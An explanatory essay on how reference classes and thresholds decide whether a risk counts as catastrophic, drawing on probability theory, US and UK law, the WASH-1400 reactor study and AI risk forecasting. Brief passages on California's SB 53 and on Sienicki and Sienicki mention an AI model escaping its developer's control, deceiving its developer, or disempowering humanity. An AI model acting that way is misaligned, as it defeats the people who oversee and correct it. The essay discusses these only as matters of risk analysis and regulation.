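# How comparisons with other disasters decide whether a risk counts as catastrophic, from climate change to AI

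## What a reference class is and why the label "catastrophic" depends on one

A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares an uncertain event in order to estimate its probability. Insurers, researchers and governments use such comparisons to judge hazards ranging from car crashes to asteroid impacts, pandemics, climate change and new technologies. The choice of class can greatly change the estimate. In 2023, one researcher collected reference classes for estimating the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) causes human extinction within about fifty years. Classing AGI with other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids, supernovae and bioweapons, gave an average near 0.005%. Classing it with newly capable species, whose arrival has sometimes wiped out older ones, gave about 6.7%,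 more than a thousand times as high. A government could reasonably ignore a 0.005% risk of extinction but would struggle to justify ignoring a 6.7% risk.

### Base rates, priors and two views of a case

Car insurance is an easy case because an insurer can estimate how likely a new customer is to crash by counting how many past drivers in the same city crashed in a year. Those drivers are the reference class. The share who crashed is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, per case or per year. If the insurer also knows the customer's age and type of car, it can narrow the class to drivers who match on those too. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential), such estimates might vary by 20% or so with the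 choice of past data, which an insurer can tolerate.

The base rate then usually serves as a prior, the probability someone holds before considering evidence specific to the case. In the McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated this with the example of guessing a woman's height. Someone who knows only which city she lives in should guess the average height of women there. If they then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, they should adjust the guess.

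Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky named the two halves of that procedure. The outside view means estimating from similar past cases, and the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case at hand. An entry titled *inside outside view* on the forum LessWrong gives an example. A person who thinks they can do 20% of a project per day expects to finish in five days. If they instead recall that they finished every earlier project just before its deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, they expect to finish in thirty. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers rely heavily on the inside view. They treat each problem as unique, anchor on plans and scenarios, and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes them too optimistic. With disasters, the same habit could plausibly produce too much alarm, since people can also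 anchor on a detailed story of collapse.

Kahneman attached a condition to his advice, though. The outside view shows roughly where the answer lies *if* the class is properly chosen. When an outside-view forecast about his own team's project turned out spectacularly accurate, he called the accuracy a fluke and declined to count it as evidence for the method. (People have since stretched the phrase "outside view" to cover looser things than counting similar cases, as the LessWrong entry also notes, so it is worth asking anyone who invokes it which cases they counted.)

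### The reference class problem

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "properly chosen". One event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone don't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

The Victorian logician John Venn gave an early and very clear account of the reference class problem, using an imaginary man named John Smith. Suppose that 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, 90 in 100 residents of India do, and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer, so each class gives him a different chance of surviving the year. Venn considered this sort of conflict mild when the classes nest inside one another, because it is then sensible to prefer the narrower class, which resembles Smith in more respects, and to stop narrowing when too few cases remain to give a stable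 average. This rule is a compromise, since a class of people exactly like Smith would have only one member, too few to compute a useful rate.

Venn's aggravated form of the problem has no such rule. Suppose nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. Smith is English and has consumption. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite advice for him, and neither class contains the other. Venn granted that anyone forced to choose would use the consumption figure, because a man's lungs have more to do with his health than his birthplace does. But he pointed out that this reason comes from outside the two statistics. I think the most useful point in his treatment is that people choose between classes by appealing to a belief about causes, so anyone who doubts the belief can reject the class.

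The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the problem in terms of sequences of trials, in which a selection from a sequence can have a different probability from the whole sequence. The rule now named after him, which is much like Venn's, is to use the most specific class for which you have a warranted and reasonably precise frequency. This rule doesn't settle the Madeira example, where the most specific class, consumptive English people, is the one without figures. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues against the pessimists that we can often reach a reasonable conclusion even then.

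A puzzle that Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, take from the legal literature has the same shape and comes with a full set of numbers. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten pay. Ten of the attendees are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as an attendee, 10% if he counts as a Scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. (Taken literally, the numbers give the answer away. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, only ten people paid, and Alfred is the only person in both groups, so he must have paid. With eleven payers the puzzle works again.)

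Roth and Tolbert use the case to explain why insurers can manage the reference class problem: they make thousands of predictions and see how they turn out. If two statistical models fit all the known averages but disagree about a large group of customers, that group is itself a reference class. The insurer can check what happened to its members, find that at least one model was wrong about them, and correct it. Two equally well-supported models therefore cannot go on disagreeing about a large part of the population. Nobody can correct a single forecast about Alfred this way. A forecast of human extinction is about as close to Alfred's case as a forecast can be, since nobody could observe many extinctions and revise the model.

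On the simplest frequency definition of probability, the probability of an attribute is the share of a reference class that has it, so it changes with the class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a philosopher wondering whether he will live to 80. He has one probability as a male, another as a non-smoker and perhaps another as a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, but no single probability independent of these classes. Many philosophers have considered this fatal to the frequency interpretation.

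The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), replied that versions of all the main rivals have the same trouble. It is fairly easy to see where it enters each of them:

- The classical interpretation counts equally possible outcomes, and someone has to decide how to divide the possibilities into outcomes.
- The logical interpretation, which Rudolf Carnap developed, measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap's results depend on the language in which one states the hypothesis, and on a free parameter that fixes how much weight past observations get.
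- The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Someone still has to specify the set-up: the die alone, say, or the die together with the way a person throws it.
- The subjective interpretation treats probability as a person's degree of belief, which one can measure by the price at which they would buy or sell a bet.

Treating probability as a degree of belief does not remove the need for a reference class. This interpretation matters most here because a forecaster who gives a probability of extinction is normally reporting a degree of belief. A person can believe something to degree 5% without naming any class. But if rationality requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, one forecaster can hold 0.005% and another 6.7% without either making a mistake, and a third person learns nothing about which to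 follow. If beliefs should also reflect observed frequencies, the forecaster has to say which frequencies, and that requires choosing a reference class. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly concludes that the hard question is which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief, and that relabeling the probabilities does not answer it.

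Some reference classes are more informative than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class made up of the entry's author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Half its members are under seven feet tall, but nobody would estimate the author's height from that. A class is more informative when the process that produced its members is similar to the process that will produce the event in question. Coin tosses meet this test very well, car crashes meet it well, and political events do worse. When Greece seemed about to leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever done so, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that the event could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues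 that extinction from AI is so much less like past events that no class supports a number. Whether that is right depends on how much similarity a rough estimate needs. The essay gives no cutoff, and it describes the difference from car insurance as one of degree.

### Severity and likelihood

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm above a stated threshold. In ordinary use, however, people who call a hazard "catastrophic" tend to mean both that the harm would be large enough and that it is likely enough to matter. An alien invasion would easily do enough harm, but governments spend nothing preparing for one because they do not believe it is likely enough. Car crashes are certain to happen this week in a large country, but no single crash does enough harm to be a catastrophe.

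The chance of a catastrophe from some kind of event is the chance that the event happens, multiplied by the chance that its harm passes the threshold if it does. If an event has a 1% chance of happening this century, and one such event in ten would pass the threshold, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. Evidence about one factor does not change the other. If a historian shows that nine such events in ten would pass the threshold, the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.9%, but the chance of the event itself is still 1%.

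Many comparisons bear on only one factor, either likelihood or severity. The Industrial Revolution gives some idea of how thoroughly a technology can remake society, and the animals that died out after humans arrived give some idea of what can happen to less capable species. The essay on AI risk estimates objects that neither bears much on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The objection is sound for likelihood, but the same cases may still be decent evidence about how severe the outcome would be if people built such a system and lost control of it. Other comparisons bear only on likelihood. The share of car models that manufacturers recall is evidence about how often a new product has a serious flaw, but not about how many people a flaw in a quite different product would kill.

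Asteroids are unusual in that researchers can estimate both how often large impacts occur and how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe. They extrapolate the frequency from thousands of observed small impacts and estimate the energy separately. They can do this because an impact is a purely physical process.

### Fat tails and deep uncertainty

Even a well-chosen class can mislead if the worst cases are missing from it. A quantity has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become only slowly rarer as they grow larger, so events many times the usual size remain a real possibility. Adult height has no fat tail, so no one will ever meet a person twice as tall as the tallest on record. When the harm from a type of disaster has a fat tail, a single event can do more harm than all the earlier ones combined, and an average taken before that event will be far too low.

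Deep uncertainty is a different problem, in which experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities, so they have no justification for choosing a single distribution. More data of the same kind may not help, because the experts disagree about what the data are a sample of.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the final probability in a risk estimate must include the chance that the estimate is wrong, and that for unlikely, very harmful events this chance often outweighs everything else in the calculation. If a model puts a risk at one in a billion and there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is badly wrong, the chance of error deserves most of the attention. Someone has to judge both that chance and the risk that would remain if the model were wrong, because the model can't supply either number.

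These difficulties arise at different steps in an argument, and the order of the steps matters. The analyst first sets a threshold, because without one nobody can tell which past events count as catastrophes. The analyst then chooses which events to compare with and counts how often they occurred and how much harm they did. The next step is to extend the count to events larger than any on record or, for a hazard with no record, to use models and expert forecasts. Climate change and AI make all of these steps harder, and how reliable the comparisons are in those two cases determines how much they can help set priorities.

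## Setting the threshold for a catastrophe

Any threshold for catastrophe involves four choices: how large the harm must be, what unit it is measured in, how quickly it must happen, and whether it must be permanent. People who argue about catastrophic risk often state only the first, though the other three can affect whether a risk counts as catastrophic just as much.

The unit matters because the same event can look very different when measured in deaths, share of population or money. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3% to 5% of the world's population. The same number of deaths today would be about 1%. A threshold set in absolute deaths therefore gets easier to reach as the population grows, unlike one set as a share of population. Measuring in money distorts comparisons differently, since a storm that hits an expensive coastline can do far more damage in dollars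 than one that kills many more people in a poor country.

Some definitions count people affected instead of people killed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, over a wide area, and recovery remains possible. It gives the 1918 influenza pandemic as an example, although the pandemic killed less than 10% of the world's population. Mass unemployment could also qualify under this definition, even if nobody died.

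The probability of a catastrophe depends on two periods. One is the window within which the harm must occur, such as five years. The other is the horizon the probability covers, such as a century. A hazard with a 1% chance per year has about a 5% chance over five years and a 63% chance over a hundred, even though the event would be equally bad in either case. Anyone comparing two published probabilities has to check both periods.

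Reversibility usually separates catastrophic risks from existential ones, and Grey and Segerie draw the line there too.

### Definitions in use

The American judge Richard Posner, in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), wrote about harm so great and sudden that it seems to break with everything before it, but he set no minimum number of deaths. Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), considered 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage too little for a global catastrophe and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion enough, which left a wide gap between the two. The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, needed a rule that would settle every case, so they defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

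The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", but it sets no numerical threshold. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction alone, which is narrower than the usual sense. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the first assessment under the Act, kept much the same wording.

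California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk far more exactly. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these causes: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures and causes, according to New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

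The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores the impact of emergencies from 1 to 5 and labels the top score "catastrophic". Its examples of level-5 harm include more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties and tens of billions of pounds in costs. Officials score each hazard on seven dimensions and combine the results, so exceeding one of these figures does not guarantee the label.

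| Definition | Size and unit | Time limit on the harm | Must it be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner (2004) | Very great harm, no figure | Sudden | No |
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is not | None stated | No |
| Forecasting tournament (2022) | 10% of humanity dead | Five years | No |
| US Act, global catastrophic risk | Serious harm or setback to civilization worldwide | None, but refers to "events or incidents" | No |
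| US Act, existential risk | Human extinction | None | Yes, by its nature |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A single incident | No |
| UK register, level 5 | For example, over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds | A discrete emergency | No |

With about 8.2 billion people alive, the tournament's threshold is 820 million deaths. That is more than 16 million times the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53. The gap is even wider because serious injuries alone can meet California's threshold.

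These definitions serve different purposes, so they can reasonably differ widely. A state that wants companies to disclose a danger has good reason to set a low threshold, because disclosure costs little compared with a disaster. British emergency planners need to know what would overwhelm their country's hospitals and power grid, and they rate a national power outage and the loss of drinking water as catastrophic, alongside a pandemic. Researchers interested in humanity's long-term survival can ignore nearly all such events.

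People go wrong when they apply a probability estimated under one definition of catastrophe to another. If an AI company reports a 2% chance of a catastrophe as California defines it, the company has not estimated the chance that 820 million people will die. Conversely, a forecaster who thinks the death of 10% of humanity is very unlikely may still expect an AI-assisted attack that kills a hundred people.

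### Four disasters under the same definitions

These thresholds give very different results when applied to the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, the Second World War and COVID-19. The last column uses only SB 53's figures for harm. Under the full law, none of the four events would count, because no AI model was involved.

| Event | Posner | Bostrom and Ćirković | 10% dead in five years | US Act | UK level 5 | SB 53, figures only |
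|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| 1918 influenza | Yes | Yes | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Second World War | Arguable | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Arguable | Depends on the count | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |

Of the four disasters, only the Black Death may plausibly have killed a tenth of humanity in about five years. It killed about a third of Europe's people, but Europe held only perhaps a fifth of the world's population, so whether the total reached a tenth depends on deaths in Asia and North Africa, which historians know much less about. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of humanity, well below the threshold. Yet it was a catastrophe in the everyday sense of the word, which is a good reason for writers to say "10% of humanity" when they mean that.

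The definitions differ most on COVID-19. The Record, a news site, reports more than 200,000 deaths associated with it in the United Kingdom, over 200 times the register's example for level 5. Governments confirmed about 7 million deaths worldwide, which is in the range that Bostrom and Ćirković left undecided. Estimates of excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal years, reach 15 million or more, which would put COVID-19 above their upper figure. The pandemic still killed well under 1% of humanity.

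It is unclear whether COVID-19, though certainly sudden, did enough harm to meet Posner's test. The war did enormous harm, but it may not count as sudden, because the harm built up over six years of fighting and followed years of visible preparation. The US Act leaves similar room for argument, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a pandemic set back civilization if economies recovered from it within a few years.

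### Legal duties that follow from the label

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its heaviest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarize their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internally used models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

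Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The figure of 50 people determines what companies must plan for, but an incident can be reportable when far fewer are hurt. A loss of control that injures one person qualifies, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

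Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law shortens the ordinary reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither state bars a company from releasing a model merely because an assessment finds a catastrophic risk.

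Both laws specify how severe the harm must be, but they cover a "foreseeable and material" risk of it without attaching a probability to those words. Two companies could agree that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill 60 people and still disagree about whether the law applies.

The US Act places its duties on the federal government. The U.S. Code calls for a report that lists potential catastrophic and existential threats, even very unlikely ones, and forecasts whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years. Officials use the British label to decide what emergency services and local authorities should prepare for.

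### Slow harms and the time window

A short time window can exclude a harm that is very large in total. Antimicrobial resistance, in which germs evolve to survive treatment, kills about 7,600 people a year in the United Kingdom and almost 1.3 million worldwide, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023). At that rate, UK deaths pass 1,000 about every seven weeks. But officials leave it off the register's matrix because they class it as a chronic risk, one that does continuous damage over years. Worldwide, it would pass Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths in about eight years, but it would never come near killing 10% of humanity within five years.

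The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) names both climate change and AI as chronic risks, which officials assess by a separate method. "Catastrophic" is a score on the matrix for acute emergencies, so neither climate change nor AI can receive it as a whole. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition treated AI as a chronic risk. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. The government also asks officials to show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, so climate change enters the register indirectly, through floods and heatwaves.

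American law also emphasizes sudden disasters over gradual ones, though less strongly. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* lists the threats that federal agencies must assess, and the climate entry is "sudden severe climate shifts". Gradual warming could still fit the Act's general definition if it set back civilization, though the words "events or incidents" make that harder to argue.

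There is a case for a short window. About 60 million people die every year from all causes, so 820 million die in less than fourteen years without any catastrophe. Heart and circulatory disease alone would reach that total in a little over forty years. Without a time limit, almost any common cause of death would count as a catastrophe. Sudden harm is also worse in one way, because it can overwhelm hospitals and food supplies that could cope with the same harm spread over decades. Slower harm gives people time to build sea walls or develop new drugs. A forecaster can also check whether 10% of humanity died within five years much more easily than whether a century of decline had one cause.

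But counting only excess deaths over a longer stated period would also solve the problem of ordinary deaths. Time to adapt helps only if people use it, and a slow process may do permanent damage before anyone agrees that it is dangerous. The British government itself gives sea-level rise as one example of a permanent change. The single-incident rule in SB 53 also leaves a gap, because a model could contribute to ten deaths in each of a hundred separate incidents, a thousand in total, without ever passing the threshold.

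Some researchers on AI risk consider both sudden and gradual routes to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as widespread, significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. It treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as two separate risks, both potentially catastrophic.

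A short time window works well for emergency planning but much less well for deciding which hazards matter most. It also distorts comparisons, because an analyst who collects only sudden disasters may conclude that slow hazards are never catastrophic, when the definition excluded them from the start. The reverse error is to add up fifty years of deaths from warming and compare the total with the worst single year of a pandemic. Either window can be fair if the analyst applies it to every hazard in the comparison.

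### Extinction, collapse and loss of control as separate endpoints

The definitions so far mostly treat severity as a single scale, on which a worse catastrophe is one with more deaths or damage and extinction lies at the far end. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject that picture. They distinguish three endpoints:

- **Human extinction**, in which no members of *Homo sapiens* remain alive.
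- **Irreversible civilizational collapse**, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilized future.
- **Permanent human disempowerment**, in which people permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilization goes, perhaps while remaining numerous and prosperous.

Death tolls cannot rank the three endpoints. If a plague killed 60% of humanity and the survivors rebuilt within two centuries, none of the endpoints would have occurred, despite a death toll far beyond any in history. The third endpoint would have occurred if people gradually handed every important decision to AI systems until they could no longer take any of them back, even if nobody died. The four disasters above were all recoverable, so none is an example of permanent loss on a global scale, however accurately their deaths are counted.

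This affects how one calculates a probability. A common shortcut is to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe and multiply it by the chance that humanity never recovers. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this leaves out the existential outcomes that no catastrophe precedes:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

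To use invented numbers, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the chance of permanent loss if one occurs is also 10%, multiplying them gives a 1% existential risk. If there is also a 2% chance of gradual, permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, the total is 3%, and multiplying misses two thirds of the risk. If "catastrophe" means 10% of humanity dying, a forecaster could consistently think an existential outcome *more* likely than a catastrophe, though this would look like a contradiction to anyone who places both on a single scale of severity.

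Governments have limited budgets and must rank the endpoints somehow, but the ranking depends on what people value, and using a count of deaths would only hide that judgment. Disempowerment is the hardest to rank because people disagree about whose influence matters and how much influence those people would need to keep. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that classing disempowerment as existential involves such value judgments.

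It is also hard to show that a loss would be permanent. A society that has not recovered after a century might still recover in the next, so even a very long collapse is not necessarily irreversible. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain what would keep preventing recovery, and showing that the initial disaster would be severe does not explain that.

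## Choosing which past events to compare with

Once an analyst has set a threshold, the next job is to find past events that can say something about the hazard. A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. State the outcome and the mechanism that would produce it. "A nuclear accident" is too vague to compare with anything. "Cooling fails at an American power reactor, the core melts, radioactive material escapes and at least 1,000 people die within a year" is specific enough.
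2. List the candidate classes before looking up their rates.
3. Test each class, and drop those that fail badly.
4. Report the rates from all the classes that remain, including the highest and lowest, and say which classes you dropped and why.

The second step is the easiest to skip. Someone who already has an answer in mind will tend to find a class of past events that supports it, which can make a risk look too small or too large. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates and noted that the nuclear war researcher Martin Hellman had openly picked his evidence so as not to appear "alarmist". Experts can't forget the rates they already know, but they can ask someone who disagrees with them to add classes to the list.

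### Four tests for a class

The past events should come about in much the same way as the event in question. In the 1970s, engineers who wanted to know how often a reactor's steel pressure vessel might burst could look at the long record of pressure vessels in other industries. But Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that those vessels had not been under high pressure and intense radiation at the same time. If radiation weakens steel, the industrial record would understate how often reactor vessels burst.

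To calculate the rate of an event, you need a denominator, which is the number of occasions on which the event could have happened. For reactors, this can be counted in reactor-years, each of which is one reactor running for one year. By 1978 the largest American commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record is compatible with any rate up to about 1% a year (at the usual 95% confidence level), so it could not show that the true rate was as low as 1 in 20,000, the official estimate at the time. The US Navy had another 2,000 reactor-years. If those included no core melts either, adding them would lower the limit to about 0.13%, but Lewis and colleagues doubted that naval experience applied to commercial plants. The category "great engineering failures" has no such denominator, because nobody knows how many projects could have failed that badly but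 didn't.

The rule for choosing past events should not depend on how they turned out. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often fires at nuclear power plants damage the reactor, and collects examples from newspaper archives. Newspapers rarely report small fires, so the rate will come out too high. A better rule is to count every fire in the plants' maintenance logs, because this includes fires regardless of how they ended.

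**Stability over time.** The process should not have changed much between the past cases and the new one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A reader might infer that 1,000 reactors operating in 2000 would have a 1 in 20 chance of a melt that year. The study rejected this calculation because it assumes that reactors built over the next 25 years would be no safer than those of 1975, whereas cars and aircraft had become safer per vehicle as people gained experience. The warning is fair, but change can also make things worse, and an analyst who expects improvement should say what will cause it.

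Few classes of past events pass all four tests, and the causal test always involves some judgment. People who agree on the comparison can still reach different estimates. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker gets infected by the chance that biosecurity then fails. The estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

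### Broad and narrow classes

Venn's rule is to keep narrowing a class until too few cases remain, but it doesn't specify exactly where to stop. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes Tetlock's three classes of past events to compare with a Greek exit from the euro. From broad to narrow, they are failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, and forced currency conversions.

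Narrowing the class of past events makes the estimated rate less certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 comparable negotiations collapsed. The rate is 10%, with a range of about 8% to 12% from chance variation alone. If 1 country in a narrow class of 10 left its agreement, the rate is again 10%, but the range is 0.3% to 45%. The narrow class is worth using only if its closer resemblance to the current case removes more error than its small size adds.

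Tetlock's "broad" and "narrow" classes also don't nest neatly. Argentina forcibly converted dollar bank deposits into pesos in 2002 without leaving any currency union, so a forced conversion need not involve leaving an agreement. The choice is therefore closer to Venn's case of the consumptive Englishman in Madeira, where neither class contained the other.

Listing the steps that would lead to an event helps a forecaster choose comparisons. For Greece to leave the euro in 2015, talks with its creditors had to fail, its government had to decide to leave (or find that it had no other way to pay its bills), and it then had to introduce a new currency. Failed negotiations are evidence about whether the talks would fail. Past withdrawals are better evidence about what governments do after talks fail, and currency conversions mostly show how the last step goes. A forecaster can use each class for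 its own part of the question and doesn't have to decide which one Greece belonged to. Greece eventually reached a deal with its creditors and kept the euro.

### Reactors and meteorites

The best-known official attempt to judge a new hazard by comparison is the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started it in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT. Some officials wanted to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*, an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock. That commission was new and had taken over regulation by the time the study came out in October 1975.

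No commercial reactor had melted down, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate the risk. They drew "event trees", which trace the possible consequences of an initial failure such as a broken pipe, and "fault trees", which work backward from the failure of a safety system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. They combined the failure rates of the parts. With 100 reactors running, they expected one core melt in about 200 years, and they expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant.

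The executive summary compared these results with hazards that readers already knew:

| Event in the United States | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Airplane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
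| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

A reader would naturally conclude that reactors were about as dangerous as meteorites. The summary gave an individual's yearly chance of dying as 1 in 5 billion for a reactor accident and 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

In 1977 the commission appointed a review group of critics, defenders and newcomers under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group thought that the method was sound and the study was a real advance, but it was much more critical of the numbers and the summary. It thought the summary begged "all sorts of questions" by comparing reactors with cars, drowning and hurricanes, each of which has its own pattern of risks and benefits.

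One problem was that the graphs counted only early deaths, those within about a year of the accident. The team explained in a footnote that nobody had matching data on the long-term harm from other disasters. A one-year window was reasonable for hurricanes, but it left out most of the harm from reactors, including the delayed cancers that are a large part of what people fear from radiation. For an accident with odds of one in a million per reactor per year, the study's own figures imply fewer than 10 early deaths but 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked the team to label the graphs "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", and Lewis and colleagues called the lack of response egregious.

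The figures in the table also came from very different kinds of evidence. Many deadly hurricanes had struck the United States, while the reactor figures came from a calculation. Reviewers had asked the team to mark where each comparison curve passed from recorded events to extrapolation, but the team didn't. The summary gave the reactor probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the true uncertainty was much larger. Data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the team had dealt poorly with failures that disable several safety systems at once. An earthquake, for example, shakes the whole plant, so it may disable both a pump and its backup.

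Even the team's defense of fault trees relied on poorly chosen cases. The team had shown 50 cases in which fault trees predicted a failure rate to within a factor of four. Lewis and colleagues noticed that these involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure depends on a single part with a known failure rate. Such cases are weak evidence that fault trees can predict the failure rate of a whole reactor.

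On January 18, 1979, the commission responded with a policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable. Staff could still use the study's trees to work out which failures mattered most, and the commission wanted them to use such methods more widely. But anyone comparing the study's overall results with other hazards now had to state the wide uncertainty and mention how hard it is to be confident in an estimate far below what experience alone can support.

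Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Wellock credits the accident with reviving the study, because Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. One accident can't settle whether the study's overall probability was right, but it counts against such a low figure. If American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would have given only a 2% chance of any core melt. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, had disagreed with the study's critics. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concludes that the study's results were probably pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Even a rate four times as high would have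 given only an 8% chance of a core melt.

### Reference class tennis

The commission's experts agreed on what a reactor was. But when people disagree about what kind of thing they are dealing with, each can choose the class of past events that supports their side, and the argument goes back and forth without being settled. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis".

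Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a mailing list in October 2005 over when advanced AI would arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that no past situation was similar enough to support an outside view, a forecast based on how comparable cases turned out. He rejected analogies because he thought people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson (2005) suggested looking at all the occasions on which someone predicted an event supposedly unlike anything before it, and counting how often such events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find before he proposed this class, and asked why he hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N.

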